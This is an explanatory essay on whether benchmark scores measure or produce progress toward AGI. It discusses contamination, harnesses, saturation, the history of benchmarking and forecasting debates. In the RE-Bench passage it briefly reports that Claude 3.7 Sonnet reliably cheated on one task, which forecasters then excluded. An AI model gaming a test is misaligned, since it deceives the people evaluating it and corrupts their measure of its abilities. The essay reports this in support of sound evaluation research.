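# Whether benchmarks are sufficient for judging progress toward artificial general intelligence

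## What are AI benchmarks, and what would it mean for them to be enough?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence systems. There are benchmarks for recognising objects in photographs, transcribing speech, answering exam questions and repairing software, and developers usually publish a new system's scores when they release it. Scores have risen for decades, lately very fast, and many people treat them as a measure of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Researchers disagree about whether the scores measure that progress. Some expect that building tests for whatever AI cannot yet do, and then training it until it passes, will lead to AGI. Others think AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, and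 that scores can keep rising without them.

### How a benchmark works

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a problem to solve, a dataset with one portion for training and another for evaluation, a metric that turns answers into a score, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits from the 1990s. For each image, the system has to name the digit, from 0 to 9, and gets a point if its answer matches the label in the answer key. Developers may train on the first portion but not on the scored images, since a system that had memorised those digits would get full marks without being able to recognise new ones. The best current methods reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in every 10,000 digits. Many benchmarks also include a human baseline, the score people get on the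 same items. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a score of 80% is poor or good.

In symbols, suppose the test has $n$ items, $x_i$ is one question, $y_i$ its correct answer and $f(x_i)$ the system's answer. The measured error is the average

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is, in the simplest case, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Researchers want to know the expected error, the average over all the items of that kind that they might have drawn. The law of large numbers connects the two if the test items had no influence on the system, came independently from a single population, and are numerous enough. A high MNIST score is therefore good evidence about other digits from the same source. Any bolder conclusion, Freiesleben and Zezulka argue, needs assumptions from outside the test. They write this as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$: the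 measurements $M(F)$ of a set of models, together with assumptions $A$, support the inference $I$. "This program can read handwriting" takes a few assumptions. "This program is a step toward AGI" takes a great many.

Statisticians use "generalisation" to mean the step from the tested digits to other digits of the same kind. In debates about AGI, the word usually means success on tasks unlike those in a system's training, which is harder. Exams written for people are a poor guide to this second kind of generalisation. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, an exam such as the SAT does not distinguish a machine that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly, so a machine with a good mark may be unable to do what a person with that mark could do.

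Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them, which violates the requirement that the test not influence the system. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, was for a time the standard test of coding. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 after an audit. *The Automated Understudy* reports that every leading model in the audit could reproduce either the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

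Scores also depend on the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and turns during a test. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar game-like environments. The same model scored 99.9% in a harness that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

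A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. MNIST reached that point long ago, but a test can lose precision well before every system gets full marks. For example, the research group METR rates models by how long the hardest tasks they can manage would take a human programmer. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the most difficult tasks in METR's collection, METR estimated 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model was clearly better than its predecessors but that nobody could tell by how much.

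### How shared tests came to steer the field

AI's early funders had little evidence by which to judge progress. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading figures in the field, gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Like many plans of the time, the project fell far short of its goal. Much of the field's early funding came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes an official history on how DARPA's programme managers, who often lacked the expertise to assess the work, judged it by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

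In 1985 one of those managers, Allen Sears, proposed a contest instead. Teams would write programs to transcribe speech, DARPA would test the programs on recordings that no team had heard, and the team whose program got the most words right would win the grant. Every team would have to share its methods. Two teams entered the first round in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on explicit rules about language, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recorded examples which words are likely to have produced which sounds. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly, and when five more teams joined in 1988 it won by a wide margin. Counting correct words is a crude way to judge a transcript because it ignores which words matter to the meaning, but it settled a question that years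 of argument had left open, and other branches of AI adopted the contest format.

The contest that most shaped today's AI took place in 2012 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. AlexNet, a neural network, had an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design was nearly the same as that of a 1989 network, but its makers could train it on graphics cards, which let them give it 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network tunes as it learns) instead of 10,000. Research on neural networks took off the next year, while work on other methods stagnated. Koch and Peterson argue that when papers are judged by their scores, the safest career move is to make small changes to the leading method. If most researchers do this, they warn, the field may be slow to find anything radically different.

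Language models, which learn by predicting text, brought new tests and larger claims about them. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had beaten the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The company conceded that the model did not understand language at a human level. It still called the result "an important milestone toward general AI", as TechTalks' *Why we must rethink AI benchmarks* (2021) noted.

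Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has studied benchmarking for years, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reviews the usual complaints, including that competition invites gaming and that models exploit quirks in the data. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he grants that they are all true. Under statistical theory, researchers should have kept test sets locked away. Instead they put them on the internet, where thousands of people tuned their models against the same few images for years, which should have made the results worthless.

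Hardt argues that benchmarks were still useful because their rankings of models held up across datasets. Models that did better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, generally did better on ImageNet too. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. The scores themselves did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Researchers could therefore use a benchmark to choose between two methods, and the field advanced by pursuing the better ones, but they could not tell from the scores how good those methods were in absolute terms. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a benchmark score to measure the distance to AGI.

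Hardt thinks even the rankings are less reliable now. Language models train on vast amounts of web text, and evaluators don't know how much of it resembles the test, so a worse model may rank higher because it trained on more of that material. His remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before testing. On benchmarks that combine many different tasks, adding a weak model to the comparison can also change the order of the top models.

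### What "enough" could mean

Whether benchmarks are enough depends partly on what people mean by AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in 2023 that runs from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", but as Scientific American pointed out, they did not specify which tasks a system should face or how many. In the same article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) observes that those who say AI has reached human level usually have in mind well-defined tasks under supervision, while those who disagree are thinking of a system that could be trusted to work alone, or one that surpasses everybody. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive,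 Jensen Huang, both declared in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society remarked. Benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks, so they suit some of these meanings better than others. It is much harder to write a list of items with an answer key that tests whether a system can learn an unfamiliar job over months without supervision.

"Enough" is also ambiguous. Saying that benchmarks are enough could mean that their scores measure how far AI is from AGI (the measuring claim), or that training AI to pass one benchmark after another will produce AGI (the training claim). "Benchmarks are all you need" is shorthand for both, but the two claims need separate arguments, and a person can hold either without the other.

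One can believe that benchmarks measure progress toward AGI without expecting practice on them to bring it about. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats a high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, as a sign of incremental progress toward AGI, and several more years of low scores as a sign that progress is slow or absent. This claim is modest, since the essay also denies that any score, even 100%, would show that a system is AGI. Similarly, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these tests, reported that GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 was significant progress but not proof of AGI. As Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains, this is because closed puzzle environments leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world.

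Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, doubt that any benchmark can represent general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. They argue that a test of "language understanding" has the same problem as the museum, because it contains a finite set of specific tasks but is presented as a measure of an unlimited ability. They accept that such tests are useful for narrower purposes.

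History supports the training claim. Kite AI's *On the Importance of Benchmarking in AI* (2025) starts from the statistician David Donoho's observation that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those fields that applied shared tests systematically. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, defends a version of the claim in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with fellow researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Demski compares AI development to whack-a-mole with unlimited retries. Somebody publishes a benchmark that exposes a weakness, and developers train models until the weakness is gone. If an attempt fails, they lose only time. If the weaknesses are many and separate, this could continue until no important ones are left.

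That argument does not require the scores to be accurate. Demski notes that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did very well on the mathematics part of the SAT but still made elementary mistakes in arithmetic. Similarly, when a pupil drills past papers, the marks on those papers soon stop being informative, though the drilling may still teach the subject. The two claims are also in tension. The harder developers train toward a particular test, the less anyone can learn from its score about anything else, so anyone who holds both claims has to rely on a steady supply of new tests.

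Benson-Tilsen argues for the new-ideas view, that AGI needs conceptual breakthroughs that present methods lack. A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea about how to build learning systems, as opposed to more computing power, data or tuning. On this view, general intelligence probably takes several such ideas, and silicon does not contain them by default, just as a pile of steel is not by default a bridge. Evolution found them through an immensely rich search. Humans have found few so far, and Benson-Tilsen does not consider the performance of current AI strong evidence that they have found the rest. AGI could therefore be a long way off, though nobody can say how long. Meanwhile, whack-a-mole would produce systems that do more and more tasks without becoming much more creative.

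Demski replies that the failures seem to come from model size and training method, and that AI might help people find any missing ideas sooner by speeding up research. Both were writing before the models of 2026, but rising scores alone cannot show who is right, because both expect scores to keep rising. They disagree about how well AI will do on tasks unlike anything it has trained on.

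## Why do some researchers think benchmarks are enough?

People defend the training claim on several grounds, and the strongest case for it combines them. It has four premises:

1. Researchers can turn any shortcoming of AI into a test and train models until they pass it. A failed attempt costs only time.
2. This training can take AI past human level, because models no longer learn only from what people write.
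3. General learning methods with plenty of computing power beat designs based on human understanding, so nobody needs a theory of intelligence first.
4. A short list of gaps separates AI that passes today's benchmarks from AI that can do AI research, and forecasters can estimate how long each gap will take to close.

If these premises are right, steady work on benchmarks leads to AGI, perhaps soon. But each depends on a further assumption, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

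### Unlimited retries

The comparison with whack-a-mole began as an objection to Demski. At a live debate before the written one, an attendee named Mateusz described a pattern in arguments about AI safety. A pessimist names a way that powerful AI could cause a disaster, an optimist proposes a fix, the pessimist names another way, and so on. Eventually the pessimist points out that the fatal problem will probably be one nobody thought of, so safety needs a systematic solution rather than a series of patches. Mateusz thought Demski was in the optimist's position. Demski could suggest a remedy for each shortcoming that Benson-Tilsen raised, but Mateusz thought there would be others nobody had described yet, and that predicting AGI would arrive soon required a systematic understanding of intelligence.

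Demski replied that the first uncaught problem in a superintelligent system could kill everyone, whereas a company whose model fails a test can train another one. Capability researchers can also quickly see whether an idea works by running it, while safety ideas are much harder to evaluate.

The past decade supports Demski's view. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes it as a period in which AI overcame one supposed limitation after another. He takes two of the remaining ones seriously: AI does not keep learning on the job as people do, and it needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing.

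It is less clear whether fixing a weakness shows progress toward AGI. In the discussion under the 2025 dialogue, one commenter argued that language models were hopeless at pursuing a goal over time. As evidence, the commenter said that Anthropic's Claude had made terrible decisions when running a vending-machine business and that no model had finished a Pokémon game in a fixed harness. Another participant replied that developers had not yet trained models on such tasks but soon would. The commenter still thought that a general agent should manage tasks it had never trained on. Benson-Tilsen expected further training to fix many of these failures and would not have been very surprised to see AI managing vending machines soon, but did not think this would bring AGI much closer.

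The retry argument assumes that the list of important shortcomings is finite and that researchers can write a test for each one. Demski had found that language models explained textbook category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, very well but made basic mistakes when asked to apply it in a slightly new way. When Benson-Tilsen asked whether that conversation counted as a test, Demski said it did, because somebody could build a benchmark out of it. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this works in general. Benchmark tasks tend to be short, to resemble one another and to have a clear measure of success, because benchmarks are hard to build otherwise. Benchmarks might therefore never test for a weakness that appears only in long, creative work.

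There could also be a single deep flaw behind many of the small ones. Demski thinks this unlikely, partly because of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. Entrants adjusted the standard design, trained on the same text more times, and reached about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Demski argues that even this should have been impossible if the design couldn't learn efficiently. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski attributed the gap to the entrants' small budgets and thought a larger effort might match GPT-4, but that is a guess about how such an experiment would turn out.

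Demski's fallback argument does not require the list of weaknesses to be finite. Developers would themselves have to remove only the weaknesses that stop AI from speeding up AI research. AI could then help remove the rest.

### How high can training reach?

Retries do not help much if the training method itself has a limit. Demski first argued that GPT-1 wrote like a primary-school pupil in 2018 and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right at human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would not be odd, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as stated, and offered a better one about how the limit has moved.

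A model that only learns to predict human text can at best match what people can write in large quantities. Developers later added training on human feedback, in which a second model learns which answers people prefer and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so this training raises the limit to what they can judge. In practice the limit is lower, because people often give feedback in a hurry and the second model learns only part of their judgement.

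The next step, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 with its o1 model, was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out long chains of reasoning, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. Nobody has to write an example solution or even be able to judge the reasoning. Performance is then limited by what people can test, and they can test for performance far above their own, as they have long done with chess programs that beat every human player.

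The AI researcher Jason Wei claimed more generally in 2025 that the easier it is to verify a solution to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He called this the verifier's law. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, which includes many hard tasks. For example, a sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a few seconds to check.

A benchmark has a scoring rule, so its tasks are nearly always easy to verify. If Wei is right, AI will beat almost any benchmark people can devise, whether or not it gets better at work that is hard to score. This makes it harder to use benchmarks to measure progress toward AGI.

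Evidence from 2026 supports the part of the claim about checkable work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports demonstrations in which AI completed very large software projects with only a moderately sophisticated harness, where the results were easy and inexpensive to verify. AI seems to lag on messier work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that machine-marked tests favour clear-cut tasks, and that AI handles much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends suggest.

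The ceiling argument assumes that success spreads beyond the tested tasks. A higher ceiling in mathematics and programming is not enough, because people can judge some things that no program can, such as whether a research question is worth asking. Demski expects some spread, because training reinforces a way of reasoning and not just a set of answers. On this view, a model that keeps getting better at proving theorems will eventually have to invent new abstractions as it works. Benson-Tilsen thinks models mostly learn what is already in the data, and that the data omit most of how people think, such as the false starts that mathematicians leave out of published proofs.

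Demski also argues that a model could achieve a lot without much originality. If it knew everything people have written down and could reason reliably, it could reach every conclusion that follows from combining those facts, which Demski calls the "deductive closure" of human knowledge. It might go further by inferring general rules from examples. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function, and found that it could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen was not impressed, since the model may only have matched a new name to a concept it already had.

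In 2025 Demski admitted that models were still far from this ceiling. When asked to prove a new theorem, they would write a plausible argument that quietly assumed what it was supposed to prove, and the errors were only harder to find in newer models. Models have since become much better at mathematics. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in 2026 AI helped settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. This supports the ceiling argument, but proofs are among the easiest things to check, so we can infer little from it about how far success extends to other kinds of tasks.

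### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use ever more computing power eventually beat methods built on researchers' own knowledge. Chess programs that searched through huge numbers of moves overtook programs designed around human ideas about chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on what people knew about words and speech sounds. Sutton called the lesson bitter because building in human knowledge is satisfying and helps at first, so researchers keep doing it.

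If the pattern continues, developers can apply a general method to a benchmark, add computing power and leave the theory for later. Benson-Tilsen accepts the lesson as a warning against work such as hand-tuning wavelets, mathematical functions that researchers used to pick out features in images, but doesn't think it follows that there is nothing left to work out before AGI. On this view, the remaining work is more abstract, such as deciding how learning and feedback should be organised. Somebody also had to come up with search and learning, the two general methods that Sutton recommends.

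Demski agrees that AGI needs some ideas but expects them to be much easier to find. It seems to Demski that the choice of method matters less than using it well, since genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, perform about as well as neural networks when people put similar ingenuity and computing power into them. But Demski doubts that more computing power alone would be enough, and would put the chance of superintelligence (AI better than people at almost everything) at no more than 10% if the only change by July 2030 were training runs 568 times larger.

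This argument assumes that researchers will supply what is missing. Demski cites two recent cases in which they did, the feedback training behind ChatGPT in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. At that rate there would be time for only one or two more such changes before 2030, unless AI speeds up the research. Demski thinks it could, because the field has many ideas that nobody has had time to try. A professor's vision for a new system might take generations of graduate students thirty years to build, and AI might cut that to a few weeks. Benson-Tilsen replies that most researchers never have even one of the ideas that matter, and that ten times as much free time would not produce them ten times as fast. During the dialogue, Demski's probability of superintelligence by 2030 fell from about 50% to about 30%.

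### Benchmarks plus gaps

Unlike these arguments, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives a date. It extrapolates progress on a benchmark until the benchmark is saturated, then adds time for everything the benchmark leaves out. Lifland and Jurkovic made the forecast with professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting a "superhuman coder", not AGI itself. A company with such a system could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for each of its human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. They expected this to speed up AI research so much that more general systems would soon follow.

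Their starting point was RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a model's training code run faster. They dropped one task that a model could pass by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. On the remaining five, the median human scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human would average. Benchmark scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so they fitted a logistic curve to the record scores:

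$$s(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $s(t)$ is the best score at time $t$, $k$ is the curve's steepness, $t_0$ is its midpoint and $L$ is the highest possible score. $L$ was unknown, so they drew it from a bell curve centred on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The exact value of $L$ made little difference. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

They then listed what a model that had saturated RE-Bench might still be unable to do, and estimated how many months each gap would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. These were their median estimates:

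| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Completing tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning the specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
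| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a guide, because each estimate has a long tail of high values and adding the medians does not give the median of the total. For example, Lifland's 80% range for working without tests or detailed instructions was 0.8 to 45 months.

If the gaps add up to $G$ months and progress runs at $v$ times its 2024 pace, crossing them takes $G/v$ months. Suppose RE-Bench is saturated in July 2026. Lifland's gaps total 42.5 months, so the superhuman coder would arrive in early 2030 at the 2024 pace, or in spring 2028 at twice that pace. In the full model, the pace rose as AI took over more of the research, and there were some smaller adjustments. Its median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

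The benchmark provides little more than a starting point for these dates. Most of the forecast time comes from the gaps, and Lifland and Jurkovic had good data for only two of them: task length, and speed and cost. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, a response from the FutureSearch side, accepts the forecast for RE-Bench but argues that a model that saturates it could still be very far from replacing programmers at a real company.

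The method assumes that the list of gaps is complete and that they will close at roughly the speed of measured progress. The row for "anything else" is meant to cover omissions, including any missing conceptual breakthrough. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for it. Someone who thinks AGI requires new ideas might allow decades, and the RE-Bench curve can't be used to tell which estimate is right. Progress may also be slower on the gaps than on the benchmark, because developers can aim directly at what they can score, and an ability usually ends up on the list of gaps because nobody has found a good way to measure it. Scott Alexander, who makes a shorter version of the same argument in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, says that harder-to-measure qualities such as situational awareness seem to be improving about as fast as the benchmarks, but he calls this a subjective impression.

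The forecasters have revised their dates several times. In May 2025, Lifland's median from this method moved from 2028 to 2030. That December, the group, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced RE-Bench as the anchor with METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and the model's median for a superhuman coder moved to 2032. Most of the change came from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding, rather than from new evidence about AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone, the "automated coder", forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

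By August 2026 the group had lost some faith in the benchmark. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it was unclear what task length would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite length would. The forecasters now gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and some to those companies' revenue. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 times, estimated that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19 \approx 4.2$ doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. But the starting figure is uncertain, since Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times, while a METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low.

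In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though Rodriguez notes that this holds "at least on the kinds of tasks that we can easily measure". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large was below 4%. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the expected date should be earlier but puts the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below half.

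Since December 2025 the group has also modelled "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. This brings the argument closer to what supporters of the new-ideas view think is missing, because an AI with excellent taste could help find breakthroughs that people have not. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research which suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts at research taste, though on tasks whose answers researchers can verify.

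## Why do others think new ideas are still needed?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen expects the missing ideas to take far longer to find than Lifland's forecast allowed. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a post from July 2023, Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%, gave another 40% to 45% to the following 45 years, and guessed a median date of about 2075. Benson-Tilsen admitted that these numbers were very rough, and also used a demanding definition of AGI, as a system that, like humanity, works out how to work things out and then uses what it learns to remake the world. But the reasoning doesn't rely on a trend line, so it is an alternative to forecasts built on benchmarks.

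### Benson-Tilsen's argument

Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters little by little to reduce its errors, is one such idea, and search is another. He thinks, though without great confidence, that humanity doesn't have enough of these ideas yet.

Before looking at any actual AI, Benson-Tilsen would guess that AGI is a long way off, because a computer does not contain these ideas by default and people rarely find several deep ideas in a couple of years. Demski objects that one could argue in the same way that any unbuilt bridge is a long way off, yet bridges are much more likely to appear where people are trying to build them. Benson-Tilsen accepts that having builders helps, but replies that predicting they will finish the first bridge ever within a few years requires knowing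 what a bridge requires and how much of that remains unsolved. This reply seems to show that a large, well-funded effort is not enough to support a narrow range of dates, though it doesn't show that AGI is far away.

Benson-Tilsen claims that there is no strong evidence that researchers have found most of the ideas needed for artificial general intelligence. Demski points out that people can now talk to a computer much as they would to a person. The hardest part of the dispute is deciding what this ability shows, and therefore whether it counts as strong evidence.

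Benson-Tilsen concluded that if the evidence is weak, people should be quite uncertain and spread their probabilities over many decades. Demski did not answer this directly, but had a reason to expect superintelligence either before about 2030 or much later. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 3.55 times a year, and Demski thought that between 2028 and 2030 companies would run short of money to keep increasing it, after which progress would slow. Failure to reach superintelligence despite all that computing power would also be some evidence against present methods. Benson-Tilsen asked why the missing piece had to be either one more increase in scale or decades of work, with so little probability given to anything in between.

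The 2023 post suggests a way to model the uncertainty, using a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes for $k$ events to happen if they arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$. If the events are ideas, and $p_k$ is the probability that $k$ ideas are missing, the chance that AGI arrives within $t$ years is

$$P(T\le t)=\sum_{k}p_k\left[1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{(\lambda t)^j e^{-\lambda t}}{j!}\right]$$

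Benson-Tilsen did not fill in the numbers, but an invented example shows how the model behaves. If one important idea arrives per decade on average, and the number missing is equally likely to be anything from one to five, the chance of AGI is about 20% within ten years, 40% within twenty and 82% within fifty. If AI helps people find ideas twice as fast, which is about the largest speed-up Benson-Tilsen considers likely, the ten-year chance rises to 40%. With a tenfold speed-up, it rises to 99%. Someone can therefore agree that AGI needs five more ideas and still expect it soon, if they think AI will speed up the search enough.

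The history of belief propagation, a method for updating many connected probabilities at once, shows how hard it is to judge that speed-up. Robert Gallager published essentially the same procedure in 1962, as a way to correct errors in transmitted messages. Judea Pearl proposed belief propagation in 1982, and the computer scientist Radford Neal recognised in 1996 that the two were the same. Pearl's method looks like one that had to wait for someone to think of it, since a 1960s mainframe could have run it and faster programming would not have helped. But an AI with no originality that compared every paper with every open problem might have made the connection to Gallager's work decades earlier.

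Demski thinks this kind of matching could cause a burst of progress, because AI research has suffered for more than fifty years from nobody being able to combine the insights of all its separate papers in one system. The AI would only have to search the literature and turn the best of it into working code, while people supplied whatever originality was still necessary. Benson-Tilsen thinks the ideas that matter require deep context and long struggle, and that most of them are not already in the literature.

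### The missing update

When a machine does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people raise their estimate of the machine's intelligence. In a 2023 post, Benson-Tilsen argues that they should also lower their estimate of how much intelligence the task required, and calls this second revision the missing update.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference it can make. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that a system is generally intelligent, and $T$ the observation that it passes some test. Then

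$$P(G\mid T)=\frac{P(T\mid G)P(G)}{P(T\mid G)P(G)+P(T\mid \neg G)P(\neg G)}$$

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a system is generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent system would pass the test 90% of the time. If you think a system without general intelligence would pass only 1% of the time, a pass should raise your estimate from 10% to 91%. If you think such a system would pass half the time, your estimate should rise only to 17%. You can't learn from the pass which of these figures is right. People tend to use a figure that fits human test-takers, which may be far too low for a machine trained on most of the internet.

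Benson-Tilsen compares the arrival of language models to that of search engines. Search engines first made it possible to get a good poem from a computer with a few keystrokes. Nobody thought computers had learned to write poetry, because everyone knew a person had written the poem and the computer had only found it. A language model does much more than retrieve text, but it is harder to see how much of its performance comes from the people who wrote its training data.

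One way to find out is to look at what else the system can do. If a person talks sensibly about category theory, you can infer that they would recognise the same structures in an unfamiliar setting and could say how changing a definition would matter. In 2023 Benson-Tilsen argued that this inference fails for language models, and Demski's difficulty getting them to answer slightly unusual category theory questions was consistent with that. But models may get better at such questions, and the same reasoning should then count in their favour.

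Demski largely accepts the missing update. In 2016 Demski gave deep learning, the use of large neural networks, a 50% chance of being the right approach to AGI. Demski was then surprised that models could converse so fluently with so little understanding. One explanation is that the understanding will come later, just as the poor first cars and aeroplanes were followed by better ones. Demski also concluded that AI advances by small steps more often than expected, which makes once-a-century insights seem less necessary.

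Benson-Tilsen compares people who extend the trend to somebody who sees the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight, and predicts that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become enormously more powerful, but people had to invent several other technologies first. A graph of vehicle power could rise smoothly through all of those inventions, so it would not show when horses had reached their limit.

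The analogy is a stronger argument against the claim that present methods will reach AGI than against the claim that AGI is near. Engineers kept finding replacements for the horse, and Benson-Tilsen expects AI researchers to keep finding new methods. If they find them quickly enough, someone who extends the trend line may correctly predict when AGI will arrive but be wrong about why.

Demski preferred to compare AI's abilities to water rising exponentially behind a dam. The water was once an inch deep and is now several feet deep, so it seems reasonable to worry about a flood even without knowing exactly how high the dam is. Benson-Tilsen replied that the recent surge came from a second dam upstream, which held back human writing, and that developers have now opened this dam completely and cannot open it again. Demski thought the water from the second dam was still rushing in and might burst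 the next dam by letting AI combine existing research.

### What a benchmark leaves out

The complaint that benchmark tasks are short, clearly scored and much alike comes from a comparison with evolution. Evolution can select for a genetic change that subtly alters how a brain learns, even if the benefit takes twenty years to appear, because natural selection acts on the results of a whole life. A language model gets most of its feedback from single tasks, which are far shorter and simpler than a life. Developers also test ideas in small training runs before paying for large ones, so they mostly notice the problems that appear in small runs. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects AI to be lopsided, strongest where feedback is quick, and Demski agrees with this part of the argument.

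Reliable benchmarks are hard to build without short, similar tasks that have clear criteria for success, but these features also limit what a benchmark can cover. Short tasks let evaluators run hundreds of them, and a program can mark an answer only if success is clear. The tasks also have to resemble one another for their average to mean much, because the statistical case for trusting a score assumes that all the items come from a single population.

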